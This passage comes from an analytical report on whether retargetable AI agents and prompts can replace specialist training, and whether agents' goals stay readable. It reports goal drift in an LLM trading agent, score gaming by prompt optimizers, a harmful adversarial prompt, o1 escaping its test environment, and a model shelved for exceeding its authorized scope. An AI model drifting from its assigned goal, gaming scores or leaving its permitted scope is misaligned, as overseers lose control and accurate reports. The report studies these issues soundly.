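The theorems hold the quality of the policies fixed and ask how much more experience the general agent needs. Tirinzoni and colleagues did the reverse. They gave Meta Motivo and the specialists the same amount of practice and compared their scores. Meta Motivo trained once, for 30 million simulated steps. The appendix confirms that each TD3 specialist also trained for 30 million steps, on a single reward or pose. (The motion tracker PHC was the only exception to this budget, with 300 million.) The test included 45 rewards and 50 poses, so the specialists needed

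95 × 30 million = 2.85 billion steps

At 30 steps per simulated second, Meta Motivo trained on about 12 days of simulated time and the specialists on about three years. Each published topline score comes from five runs, which brings the specialists' total to 14.25 billion steps, not counting any specialists for the 990 test motions.

On these figures, the general controller needs no more practice than one specialist, so it saves practice from the second task onward. But step counts give an incomplete comparison. Every agent made 3 million learning updates, but each of Meta Motivo's updates trains five kinds of network (F, B, the policy, the discriminator and the human-likeness value), while TD3 trains only a policy and a value network. A specialist may also reach its final score long before 30 million steps, especially on an easy task like standing. The table shows how the break-even point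 changes under illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Number of specialists that cost as much as the general controller |
|---|---|
| Equal steps, equal computation per step | 1 |
| Each pretraining step takes three times the computation | 3 |
| A specialist needs only 3 million steps | 10 |
| Both of these | 30 |

Even 30 is well below the 95 tasks in the test, but a customer with one robot and five tasks would be better off with specialist agents.

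The motion data add to the cost. Meta Motivo trained on 29 hours of recordings, about 3.1 million frames, whereas the specialists used recordings only to set the starting positions of their episodes. The collection was public, but a company whose robot has an unusual body might have to make its own. If the recordings cost as much as 20 specialists, the break-even point in the last row of the table would rise from 30 to 50.

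The largest drawback may be the lower scores, since the standard Meta Motivo earned only 61 percent of TD3's score on rewards. If customers accepted this controller only for the ten standing, walking and running tasks, where it averaged at least 87 percent, the company would have to train specialists for the other 35 rewards. Together with pretraining, that would take 1.08 billion steps, 20 percent fewer than the 1.35 billion needed to train 45 specialists. If customers accepted the controller for all 45 rewards, the company would need 98 percent fewer steps.

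Brief practice can also raise the scores, and it takes fewer steps than training specialists. Practicing each of the 45 rewards for 300 episodes, as in the experiments by Sikchi and colleagues, would add about 4 million steps, or 14 percent of the pretraining budget. It is unclear how much of the gap between the controller and the specialists this would close.

It is also unclear how much more pretraining Meta Motivo would need to match the specialists on every task. If it needed ten times as much, pretraining would take 300 million steps, as many as ten specialists use and far fewer than the 2.85 billion used by specialists for all 95 tasks. If it needed 100 times as much, it would take 3 billion steps, slightly more than the specialists. More pretraining might not close the gap at all, because the limited length of the task vector and the pull toward human motion also lower the scores.

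## Can a prompt retarget a language-model agent as well as fine-tuning?

A good prompt can match or beat fine-tuning on some tasks. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improved prompts automatically and beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks with about a sixth of the practice runs. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with *GEPA*, concludes that a prompt alone typically can't match the gains from training an agent's weights.

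### Text or weights

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, decides what to do next and calls tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before anything else. In the notation of Tiwari and colleagues, the agent draws its response y from

y ~ π_θ(· | x, φ)

where x is the user's request, φ is the prompt and θ stands for the weights. This has the same form as the controllable policy π(a | s, z), with a piece of text in place of the task vector z.

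Suppose a language-model agent runs a home's heating, and its prompt reads "Keep the rooms warm while somebody is up, and don't waste gas." When the family goes on holiday, the owner replaces this with "Nobody is home until Sunday. Don't let the pipes freeze." This retargets the agent in a few seconds without changing its weights. It works only if the model already knows enough about boilers and pipes to act on the new prompt.

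Fine-tuning changes θ instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each score rᵢ with the average r̄ of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

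Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 12 fail, they all get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviors that a fixed model can reach, whereas fine-tuning changes which behaviors are reachable. Searching over z differs from retraining the whole network in the same way. A developer can also combine prompting and fine-tuning by prompting a fine-tuned model.

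### How a prompt optimizer searches

The owner's first wording may not be the best one. A prompt optimizer tries different wordings on example tasks and keeps those that score well. According to the overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), some optimizers simply generate many prompts and keep the best, some evolve a population of prompts, and some have a language model criticize a prompt's failures and revise it. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines evolution with criticism. The developer supplies example tasks, a scoring function and a short starting prompt, and GEPA repeats four steps:

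1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the agent on three example tasks, recording the agent's reasoning and tool calls.
2. The scoring function returns a number for each attempt and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the explanations, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. The agent tries the same three tasks with the new prompt. If its average score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

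When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt that doesn't have the highest average score. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every task. It then revises A with probability three quarters and C with probability one quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. C remains a candidate despite its low average because it solves a task that A doesn't. In a test on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always revised the prompt with the highest average.

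The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One agent answered questions that required two searches, and its starting prompt for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version instructed the agent to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the agent should search for the region.

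Prompt optimization, like a search over z, has the agent practice the new task without changing its weights. An owner who writes a new prompt but skips this practice gets the starting prompt's score.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (complete attempts) per task to train a small set of added weights, a standard way to save computation known as LoRA. The table gives scores out of 100 on test questions held out from both methods.

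| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following exact output rules (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Answering without leaking personal data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
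| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about 6 points, and nearly all of it comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents. On LiveBench, GEPA leads by less than one test question. On AIME, where the agent has to reason through hard problems without tools, GRPO gained almost 11 points and GEPA gained fewer than 5.

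GEPA also had more information than GRPO. In the two search tasks, the scoring function listed the documents that the agent had not yet found, while GRPO received only a number. GEPA is designed to learn from such explanations, but a customer who can only rate results as good or bad would benefit less from it.

The reinforcement learning may also have been too weak to serve as a topline. It had at most 150 training examples per task, and it barely changed the scores on HotpotQA and IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their appendix describes 500 training steps with an update after every 20, so GRPO changed the weights only 25 times if both figures count the same kind of step. But in a separate test on a version of HoVer, they trained all the weights instead of a small added set and found a similar gap.

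The comparison of GEPA and GRPO covers rollouts but not dollar cost. On GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, GEPA cost $86 for all six tasks and raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. There is no corresponding cost figure for GRPO, which ran only on the open model, using rented or owned graphics processors.

Developers can also move prompts between models, which they can't do with fine-tuned weights. The prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0.

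### Later tests of prompt optimizers

Later tests of GEPA on newer models found smaller and less consistent gains. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two open models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2 to 90.8 percent for DeepSeek and from 82.8 to 90.4 percent for Qwen. On 500 HotpotQA questions it helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged.

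HotpotQA had produced GEPA's largest gain in 2025, but the agent in that test had to search for its documents, whereas the 2026 models received ten paragraphs that included the two they needed. Giummarra and colleagues suggest that these models already did most of what a better prompt would have asked for. Their study measured how much a prompt can add but did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have added more.

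They also calculated how easily an optimizer can mistake luck for progress. If it tests k equally good prompts on n tasks and keeps the best, that prompt will appear to beat the original by roughly

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between two prompts across tasks. The optimizer SkillOpt edits a separate document of instructions that the model reads with its prompt. On mathematics with DeepSeek, it tested 20 versions on 50 tasks with σ = 0.24, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 8 points. The measured gain was 6 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4. A planner that picks the best of many imagined plans overestimates its score for the same reason.

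Other tests show similar shrinkage. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that researches questions and writes up the results. The score rose by 0.20 on the 24 validation tasks and by 0.08 on 500 new ones, and the smaller gain was still statistically reliable. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), one model solved 4 of 30 AIME problems on one run and 3 on the next with an identical prompt, so small differences on such a test mean little.

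An optimizer's gains also depend on how much work has already gone into the prompt. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports that GEPA improved a hand-tuned prompt for checking tool calls by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another. The new prompt was 4.5 times as long, and the model has to read it at every call. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested several optimizers on chess puzzles with eight models, at a cost of about $800 for optimization and evaluation. Optimization worked in some settings and failed in others, and it changed the ranking of the models.

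A long search for a good prompt may not be necessary. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent matched or beat the search-based optimizers on four agent benchmarks by reading a set of recorded attempts once and writing a new prompt, at a cost of about $1.60. But the method needs recordings of the agent at work and some sign of what went well. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found no significant improvement when a language model rewrote the prompt without feedback.

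### Where changing the weights does better

The clearest evidence for weight changes comes from combining them with prompts. Tiwari and colleagues alternated between GEPA and reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3 8B. In each cycle, GEPA found four to eight good prompts for the current weights, then reinforcement learning updated the weights six times while the agent practiced with all of those prompts. They fitted a curve to each training run to estimate where its accuracy would level off.

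| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Alternating with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% |

On average over these tasks, the combination also leveled off at a higher score than GEPA alone. It reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. The scores at which the methods level off are estimates, since each curve is extrapolated beyond the last training step.

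Reinforcement learning can make a model harder to retarget. When Tiwari and colleagues used it to train a model on mathematics and then on checking claims, the model's accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained by alternating reinforcement learning with GEPA learned the new task about as well as a model without the earlier training, probably because its prompts held part of what it had learned about mathematics, so its weights had changed less. A developer who keeps fine-tuning one model for a series of customers may find each new job harder to teach than the last.

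On narrower tasks, fine-tuning has beaten hand-written prompts. *HarassGuard* (2026) uses models that process images and text to detect harassment in virtual reality. In the first of its two stages, adding context to the prompt raised accuracy from 66.8 to 80.9 percent. The best prompt reached 81.5 percent, and the best fine-tuned model reached 88.1. In the second stage, context didn't help, and the best prompt reached 54.7 percent, compared with 68.9 for fine-tuning. The system is a classifier rather than an agent. The study also didn't use a prompt optimizer, which might have closed part of the gap.

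*VeriInteresting* (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning for writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Strong prompting brought some general models close to models fine-tuned for hardware, but it did not reliably recover the gains from fine-tuning when the training data matched the test. Structured prompts helped general models but harmed the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had narrowed the range of responses these models produced, and they did worse when a prompt asked for something outside it. Specialization can therefore make a model harder to retarget with a prompt.

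### What deployed teams do

In practice, most teams write prompts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 14 used models without any fine-tuning. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for certain clients, and four of those five also used unmodified models. One team used models trained with reinforcement learning.

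The teams that didn't fine-tune said it takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when a provider releases a better model. Two teams said the available models already met their needs. Running costs seldom mattered, because the agents assisted expensive experts such as doctors and senior engineers. Fine-tuning may suit agents that must respond quickly, as three of the four teams with strict time limits had changed their models' weights.

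How well a prompt works also depends on the model. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke their prompts and workflows. GEPA's prompts worked well on a second model, but that was one transfer on six benchmarks, and a company's agent may depend on many small behaviors of its current model.

Few teams used the optimizers described above. Among 53 survey responses, 34 percent reported writing prompts entirely by hand, 45 percent reported drafting them by hand with help from a language model, and 9 percent reported using an optimizer. Four of the survey's authors also helped develop GEPA, so they had no obvious reason to understate optimizer use. The teams preferred methods they could control and understand.

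The figure of 70 percent without fine-tuning comes only from the 20 interviews. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Pan and colleagues found their first teams through professional contacts, most of them in the Americas, and they warn against treating the results as estimates for the whole industry. The study also reports what teams chose without measuring what fine-tuning would have achieved in the same jobs. Most of these agents work within narrow limits, and 68 percent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A prompt may be enough for such agents but not for one that works alone all day.

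### How precisely a prompt steers

A forward-backward agent may have a good policy that the formula for z fails to select. Language models have a similar problem. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), a language model rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. People then had five attempts to prompt the same model to produce that headline without using any of its words. Across five models, they had little success. Part of the difficulty came from the ban on the headline's words and from the users' prompting skill, but customers also have to describe the results they want without having the exact words.

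Models also change things nobody asked them to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) treats a request to rewrite a text as a target on several dimensions, such as reading difficulty, and measures how far the result lands from that target. For example, a user who wants a simpler text might get one that is also less formal. Better prompts, picking the best of several responses and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning helped to varying degrees, but side effects remained a problem with all three, so changing the weights does not guarantee precision.

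In tests with a single request and response, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models became steadily harder to control as the objective became more specific. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) tested whether 13 models could adopt the outlook of different communities. Larger models did better, but models still fell considerably short of the human-validated answers, especially on ideologically sensitive subjects.

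Irrelevant text in the prompt can matter as much as the objective. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless additions that lowered a model's score while leaving the task description intact. The prompt it found, which included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76 to 10 percent. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

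### Drift from an assigned goal

During a long task, the agent also reads its own earlier actions and whatever its tools return. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether reading this material makes an agent drift from its goal. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt assigned one goal, such as minimizing the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Over 30 quarters, it received news about more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but none of these directly told it to change its goal.

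The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. The test covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs per setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

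The agents had more trouble when they were prompted to switch goals, first pursuing profits until the fund reached a certain size and then returning to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of words). The agents more often kept stocks they should have sold than bought ones they shouldn't have.

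To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behavior, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

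A forward-backward agent receives its task vector through a separate channel, so nothing it observes can alter the vector. A language-model agent receives its goal, its emails and its own history as one stream of text, so the emails and history compete with the goal. Training also contributes, since the most effective emails appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance toward pension funds, and developers train these models to be helpful. Helpfulness is a goal in the weights, like the human-likeness objective in Meta Motivo, so editing the prompt doesn't remove it.

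Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models, because the best model already scored so well on it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) continues the work by studying how pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved a planned release in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

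### Meeting the score instead of the request

A prompt optimizer tries to raise a score, but the scoring function may check none of the prompt's other requirements, such as a certain format, sources for each claim or an admission when the answer is unknown. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA and two other optimizers and counted violations of such requirements, using a criterion for harm they had set in advance.

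On HotpotQA, the optimized prompts raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, while the validity of citations fell by 11 to 42 points. Most of that drop occurred because the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format, and the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens. As a result, 14 to 47 percent of responses ended before any answer appeared. Among the complete responses, violations changed by less than 3 points, and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, no answers were cut off. The new prompts would still have broken a program that needed short responses in a fixed format, and the accuracy score did not reflect this problem.

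Some of the gains in the other experiments also came from fitting the test. Giummarra and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek's improvement in mathematics to answers that the scoring program could read, rather than to better reasoning. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, GPT-5's accuracy on legal questions rose from 68.8 to 73.4 percent when the test questions were withheld from the optimizer, and to 95.3 percent when the optimizer received feedback on them.

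An optimized prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can compare it with the original to find missing requirements. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a flawed score, but it leaves no such text to check.

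## Will demand for reusable agents keep goals as separate inputs?

Whether developers keep goals as separate inputs will depend partly on what customers pay for. The commercial case for doing so has four steps:

1. Buyers have many tasks, and the tasks change.
2. One retargetable agent costs less than a specialist for every task.
3. Developers will therefore keep a goal input.
4. People will therefore be able to read and change what agents pursue.

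If all four steps hold, overseers would get readable objectives as a by-product of ordinary business. The writers discussed below defend single steps, or something close to them, but none defends all four.

### Do buyers have many changing tasks?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) starts from the tasks people want AI systems to do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and describes human goals as "diverse and changing".

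However, a varied market justifies paying for a full goal input only when a company can't list customers' requests in advance. Suppose a heating company has a million customers, and each wants one of three things: warm rooms on working days, no gas use on holidays, or protection against frozen pipes. The company can train three specialist agents and let customers choose between them with a switch.

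Some buyers also apply one rarely changing objective to an enormous number of decisions. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses high-frequency trading and YouTube, which went from predicting the next video to choosing recommendations with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such buyers can easily recover the cost of a specialist. If a specialist costs $200,000 to train and saves a tenth of a cent per decision compared with prompting a general agent, it pays for itself after 200 million decisions. That would take 200 days for a company that makes a million decisions a day and about 55 years for one that makes 10,000 a day.

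So counting customers can give the opposite answer to counting decisions. If there are 10 companies of the larger kind and 900 of the smaller, 99 percent of customers will use the general agent, but the specialist agents will make 10 million of the 19 million decisions each day.

Specialists also go out of date. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, teams that didn't fine-tune complained that they would have to repeat any fine-tuning whenever a provider released a better model. Even the company with a million decisions a day loses money on a specialist if a new general model catches up with it after 120 days. Faster progress in general models therefore favors goal inputs over specialists.

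### Is one agent cheaper than many specialists?

Meta Motivo took no more practice steps to train than a single-task agent, by its developers' figures, although it scored lower. But Drexler expects buyers to be better off with many specialized systems. In his model, comprehensive AI services, some systems develop AI products and those products do the work. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passengers mean. To build something new, developers would reuse components they had already tested and add whatever was missing.

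Drexler gives several reasons for this. No single service needs every skill. A translation system may translate better if it knows some engineering, for example, but it doesn't need to be able to develop new AI systems. Developers who optimize a product for quality and efficiency will remove computation that doesn't help with its task. They can also test each component separately and compare competing versions.

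He acknowledges the criticism that building so many systems could be expensive, but answers that AI will increasingly automate development, including the development of new services. If he is right, retargeting would save less. If the specialist in the earlier example cost $2,000 instead of $200,000, the company with 10,000 decisions a day would recover that cost in 200 days instead of 55 years.

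Drexler's model still has a goal input at the front of the system. His list of tasks for advanced AI includes interpreting people's requests, asking for clarification and suggesting ways to carry them out, and he expects one service to coordinate the others behind a single interface. A homeowner would type a request, and the coordinator would pass the work to a heating specialist whose objective is in its weights. An overseer could read the request and see which specialists the coordinator used, but could not read every component's objective. However, a narrow component is easier to test than a general one. Drexler warns that connected services might still behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and asks for more research on when this happens.

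A company also benefits when its customers all use the same kind of system. In Drexler's example, N self-driving cars send their experience to one central learner, which gathers experience N times as fast, and each car bears 1/N of the shared training costs. This helps a specialist with many copies as much as it helps a retargetable agent. It helps much less if every customer needs a different specialist, because the company can pool the experience but must still pay to train each specialist.

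Drexler thinks the practical incentives to build general agents are weak, but he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see it done. He also worries about open-ended agents built simply to make money. A buyer who wants such an agent has a single goal that never changes.

### Why developers might keep the goal input

Seth Herd argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and learn about anything, will probably make it follow instructions rather than give it human values to act on. They could then put off deciding what those values are, and could correct the system as it improves. They would also stay in charge, which Herd expects them to like.

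Herd compares the ideal system to a good employee. An employee asked to raise sales of one product doesn't do so by taking sales from another, and one asked to open a European division shows the boss a plan before spending the budget. Ordinary customers have a similar reason to prefer such a system, since they pay for help with their own goals rather than with whatever is best for humanity. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd says developers already aim for instruction-following in practice. He now thinks it more likely than he did before, but also harder to achieve.

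The instruction is an input, but training has to put the disposition to obey it into the weights, where an owner can't read or edit it. Herd points out that an agent might follow instructions in one domain and ignore them in another. It might also take an instruction too far, for example by preventing its owner from giving new ones that would interrupt it.

The pseudonymous writer porby offers a different reason in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*. A language model trained only to predict text can continue a conversation as a helpful adviser or as a villain, depending on how the text begins. Without any opening text, it has no preference about the outside world. porby calls such systems goal agnostic, and estimates a chance of about 70 percent that developers can usefully get strongly superhuman abilities from roughly goal-agnostic designs and that the industry will drift toward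 these designs because they are more useful.

A predictor that has learned from a great deal of human writing is useful because it can fill in what the user leaves out. An agent that strictly maximizes a written objective will exploit any gap in it. If the owner of a heating agent rewards a high thermostat reading, the best policy may be to heat the thermostat and leave the rooms cold. porby stresses that an agent that fails this way is useless as well as dangerous, so a buyer who sees the failure will want a different product. A predictor can work out that the owner wants warm rooms.

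This gives buyers a reason to reject bad maximizers only when the buyers suffer the consequences. A trading firm whose agent broke the law and never got caught would have no such reason. porby concedes that strong optimizers beat weaker systems at any goal their owners can specify precisely, and that a little more agency often helps. porby's systems also differ from the agents described in most of this report. porby says goal agnosticism does not mean an optimizer with a swappable goal, whereas a forward-backward agent or a planner optimizes whatever reward it receives and so inherits every gap in that reward.

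LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that is closer to those agents. The agent uses a world model to look for actions with a low cost, and the cost plays the role of the reward. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a module called the configurator adapts the agent's perception, world model, cost and choice of actions to the task. The proposal makes an engineering argument rather than a commercial one, but it shows that a prominent researcher sees configurable costs as a route to more capable machines.

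Making an agent's cost configurable does not guarantee that people can control the agent. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to the claim that such agents would be "controllable and steerable" by arguing that nobody yet knows how to design the Intrinsic Cost module, the part of the cost that the designer builds in, so that the agent turns out as LeCun hopes. Even if that problem were solved, a person who can read the task may not be able to read the settings that the configurator derives from it, just as with a task vector z.

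### Why autonomy could make the input matter less

Gwern argues that the market will prefer AI systems that act on their own to systems that only advise people, partly because human oversight slows decisions. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, making the rest infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. Gwern adds that overseers lose their skills as they come to rely on the machine, until they introduce more errors than they catch. In chess between human–computer teams, victories eventually came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

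This is an argument against having people approve each action, but it is compatible with a goal input. Gwern's own example is that drivers want to arrive without driving, not to get good directions from Google Maps. A passenger in a self-driving car still has to enter a destination.

Autonomy changes the goals people enter and how often they enter them. An adviser needs a new question for every decision, while an autonomous trading agent may need one objective, "make money", for years. A developer could then train the objective into the weights and drop the input without inconveniencing anyone. The broader the goal, the less it helps an overseer predict what the agent will do next, even if it stays readable.

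Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions, such as when to make a trade, sooner than strategic ones, because speed is often critical in tactics. Quality matters more in strategic planning, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He thinks senior decision makers will want to keep that choice. Systems would then still need a goal input where people set objectives, but the steps below would run without human decisions.

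Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough data can always match an adviser, because it can choose to only give advice. One could construct a similar proof for retargetable agents, since a large enough network can contain every specialist's policy and so match all of them. Both proofs have the same weakness, because training may not find the policies that a network could in principle contain. The humanoid and benchmark results in earlier sections showed how much performance a general agent can lose this way.

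### How training can absorb the goal

A product can also keep a goal input after training has removed its effect. porby explains the mechanism with a text predictor trained on records of chess and antichess, a game in which players try to lose their pieces. If the model applies the preference for losing pieces to ordinary chess, it predicts the wrong move, and training weakens that tendency. The preference therefore comes to depend on which game the model is reading about. With thousands of tasks in the data, very few preferences could apply to all of them without causing errors.

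By the same reasoning, a robot should gain little from learning to read instructions that rarely vary. Suppose a warehouse fine-tunes a robot on 1,000 examples that all start with a red bin on the table. The instruction is to pack the bin in 990 of them and to inspect it in the other 10. A robot that always packs is right 99 percent of the time, so learning to read the instruction would raise its accuracy by only one percentage point. If the examples were split evenly, always packing would be wrong half the time.

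Robot experiments fit this prediction. OpenVLA-OFT ignored its instructions when the layout of the scene revealed the task, but to a buyer who asked only for the expected task, it would have appeared to follow them.

Fine-tuning a language model for general use may have a milder version of this effect. porby suspects that training GPT-4 or Claude 2 to be a "helpful assistant" built in some values that no longer depend on the prompt, though not enough to spoil the models' usefulness. The goal drift that Arike and colleagues measured is consistent with this, since the most effective distractions appealed to helpfulness.

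### What developers and their customers choose

The best evidence on deployed products comes from the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which most teams offered a promptable agent without fine-tuning and some fine-tuned only for certain clients. This fits the third step of the argument, but the teams were not choosing between equally good products, since they could rent a capable general model immediately, whereas a specialist would have required data, staff and time.

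There is less evidence from robot makers. The vision-language-action models in the earlier tests took typed instructions, but OpenVLA-OFT owed its high scores on familiar tasks to fine-tuning. Its users would have a nominally promptable product that was partly specialized in practice. The humanoid controllers that accept rewards are still research systems.

Customers also pay for initiative. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page arguing that AI systems will not remain passive tools, says that laboratories make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It also argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. An agent that gets around obstacles is more useful to a customer, unless it also gets around limits the customer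 meant to keep.

Developers can lose sales when that happens. When OpenAI shelved the model that had strayed from its authorized scope in tests, it gave up any revenue from that model, at least for a time. This shows that a developer can have its own financial reasons to want models to follow instructions, though one decision made under unusual public scrutiny doesn't establish a general pattern.

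None of this evidence compares what customers pay for a promptable agent with what they pay for a custom-trained one that does the same job. That comparison would test the commercial argument more directly than counting the teams that use each method.

### A goal input can exist without governing the agent

The fourth step assumes that if an agent has a goal input, people can read its goal. This treats three separate properties as one: the input exists, it determines what the agent does, and a person can understand it. The table shows how these properties apply to the kinds of agents in this report.

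| Agent | Goal input | Does it determine behavior? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | None | No input to follow | No |
| Planner with a written reward | Formula | Yes, if the model and search are good and no old value estimate remains | Yes |
| Forward-backward agent | Task vector z | Yes, among the policies it has learned | Only indirectly, by listing the states that score highest |
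| Meta Motivo | Task vector z | Partly, because the preference for human-like motion stays in the weights | Only indirectly |
| Masked-command humanoid controller | Speeds, positions and joint angles | Largely, with the controller filling in the rest | Yes |
| Vision-language-action model | Sentence | Only if training made the sentence necessary | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Prompt | Partly, in competition with its history, its tools' output and its training | Yes |

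An engineer can edit a task vector and the agent will act on the result, but nobody can tell from the numbers what they stand for. Prompts are readable by anyone, but the agent may not follow them.

Demand best protects the existence of a separate goal input, because a buyer with nowhere to enter a new task will notice on the first day and can choose another supplier.

Buyers are slower to notice when a goal input doesn't control what the agent does, because they find out only by changing the request while everything else stays the same. A warehouse that wants identical red bins sometimes packed and sometimes inspected will discover the problem within a shift, but one that only packs may never discover it and would have no reason to pay for a fix. Commercial pressure for agents that follow instructions is therefore strongest where buyers make varied requests in similar surroundings. It is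 weak for rare instructions, including an order to stop that the owner has never had to give.

Readability has the least commercial support, because customers mostly pay for results. If a compressed code gave the same results faster, many would accept it. But the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed preferred methods they could control and understand, which helps them find out why an agent failed. In RLZero, the version with a video that people could check also did better on the walking robot than the version without one. A readable step doesn't have to reduce performance, but the readable version may not do better in other systems.

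A readable goal also helps only if somebody reads it. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was leading the human controllers of American military drones to approve actions without real scrutiny. The same could happen to an overseer who receives thousands of prompts a day from agents that nearly always behave well.

### Who holds the input

Customers want to set an agent's goal themselves, and a developer can let them do this while hiding part of the goal input. A language-model agent usually reads the developer's standing prompt before the customer's request. If a heating company's prompt told the agent to favor one gas supplier, a homeowner who read only the household's own instructions would not see that instruction. YouTube's recommendation system similarly uses viewers' clicks to pursue an objective that the company sets.

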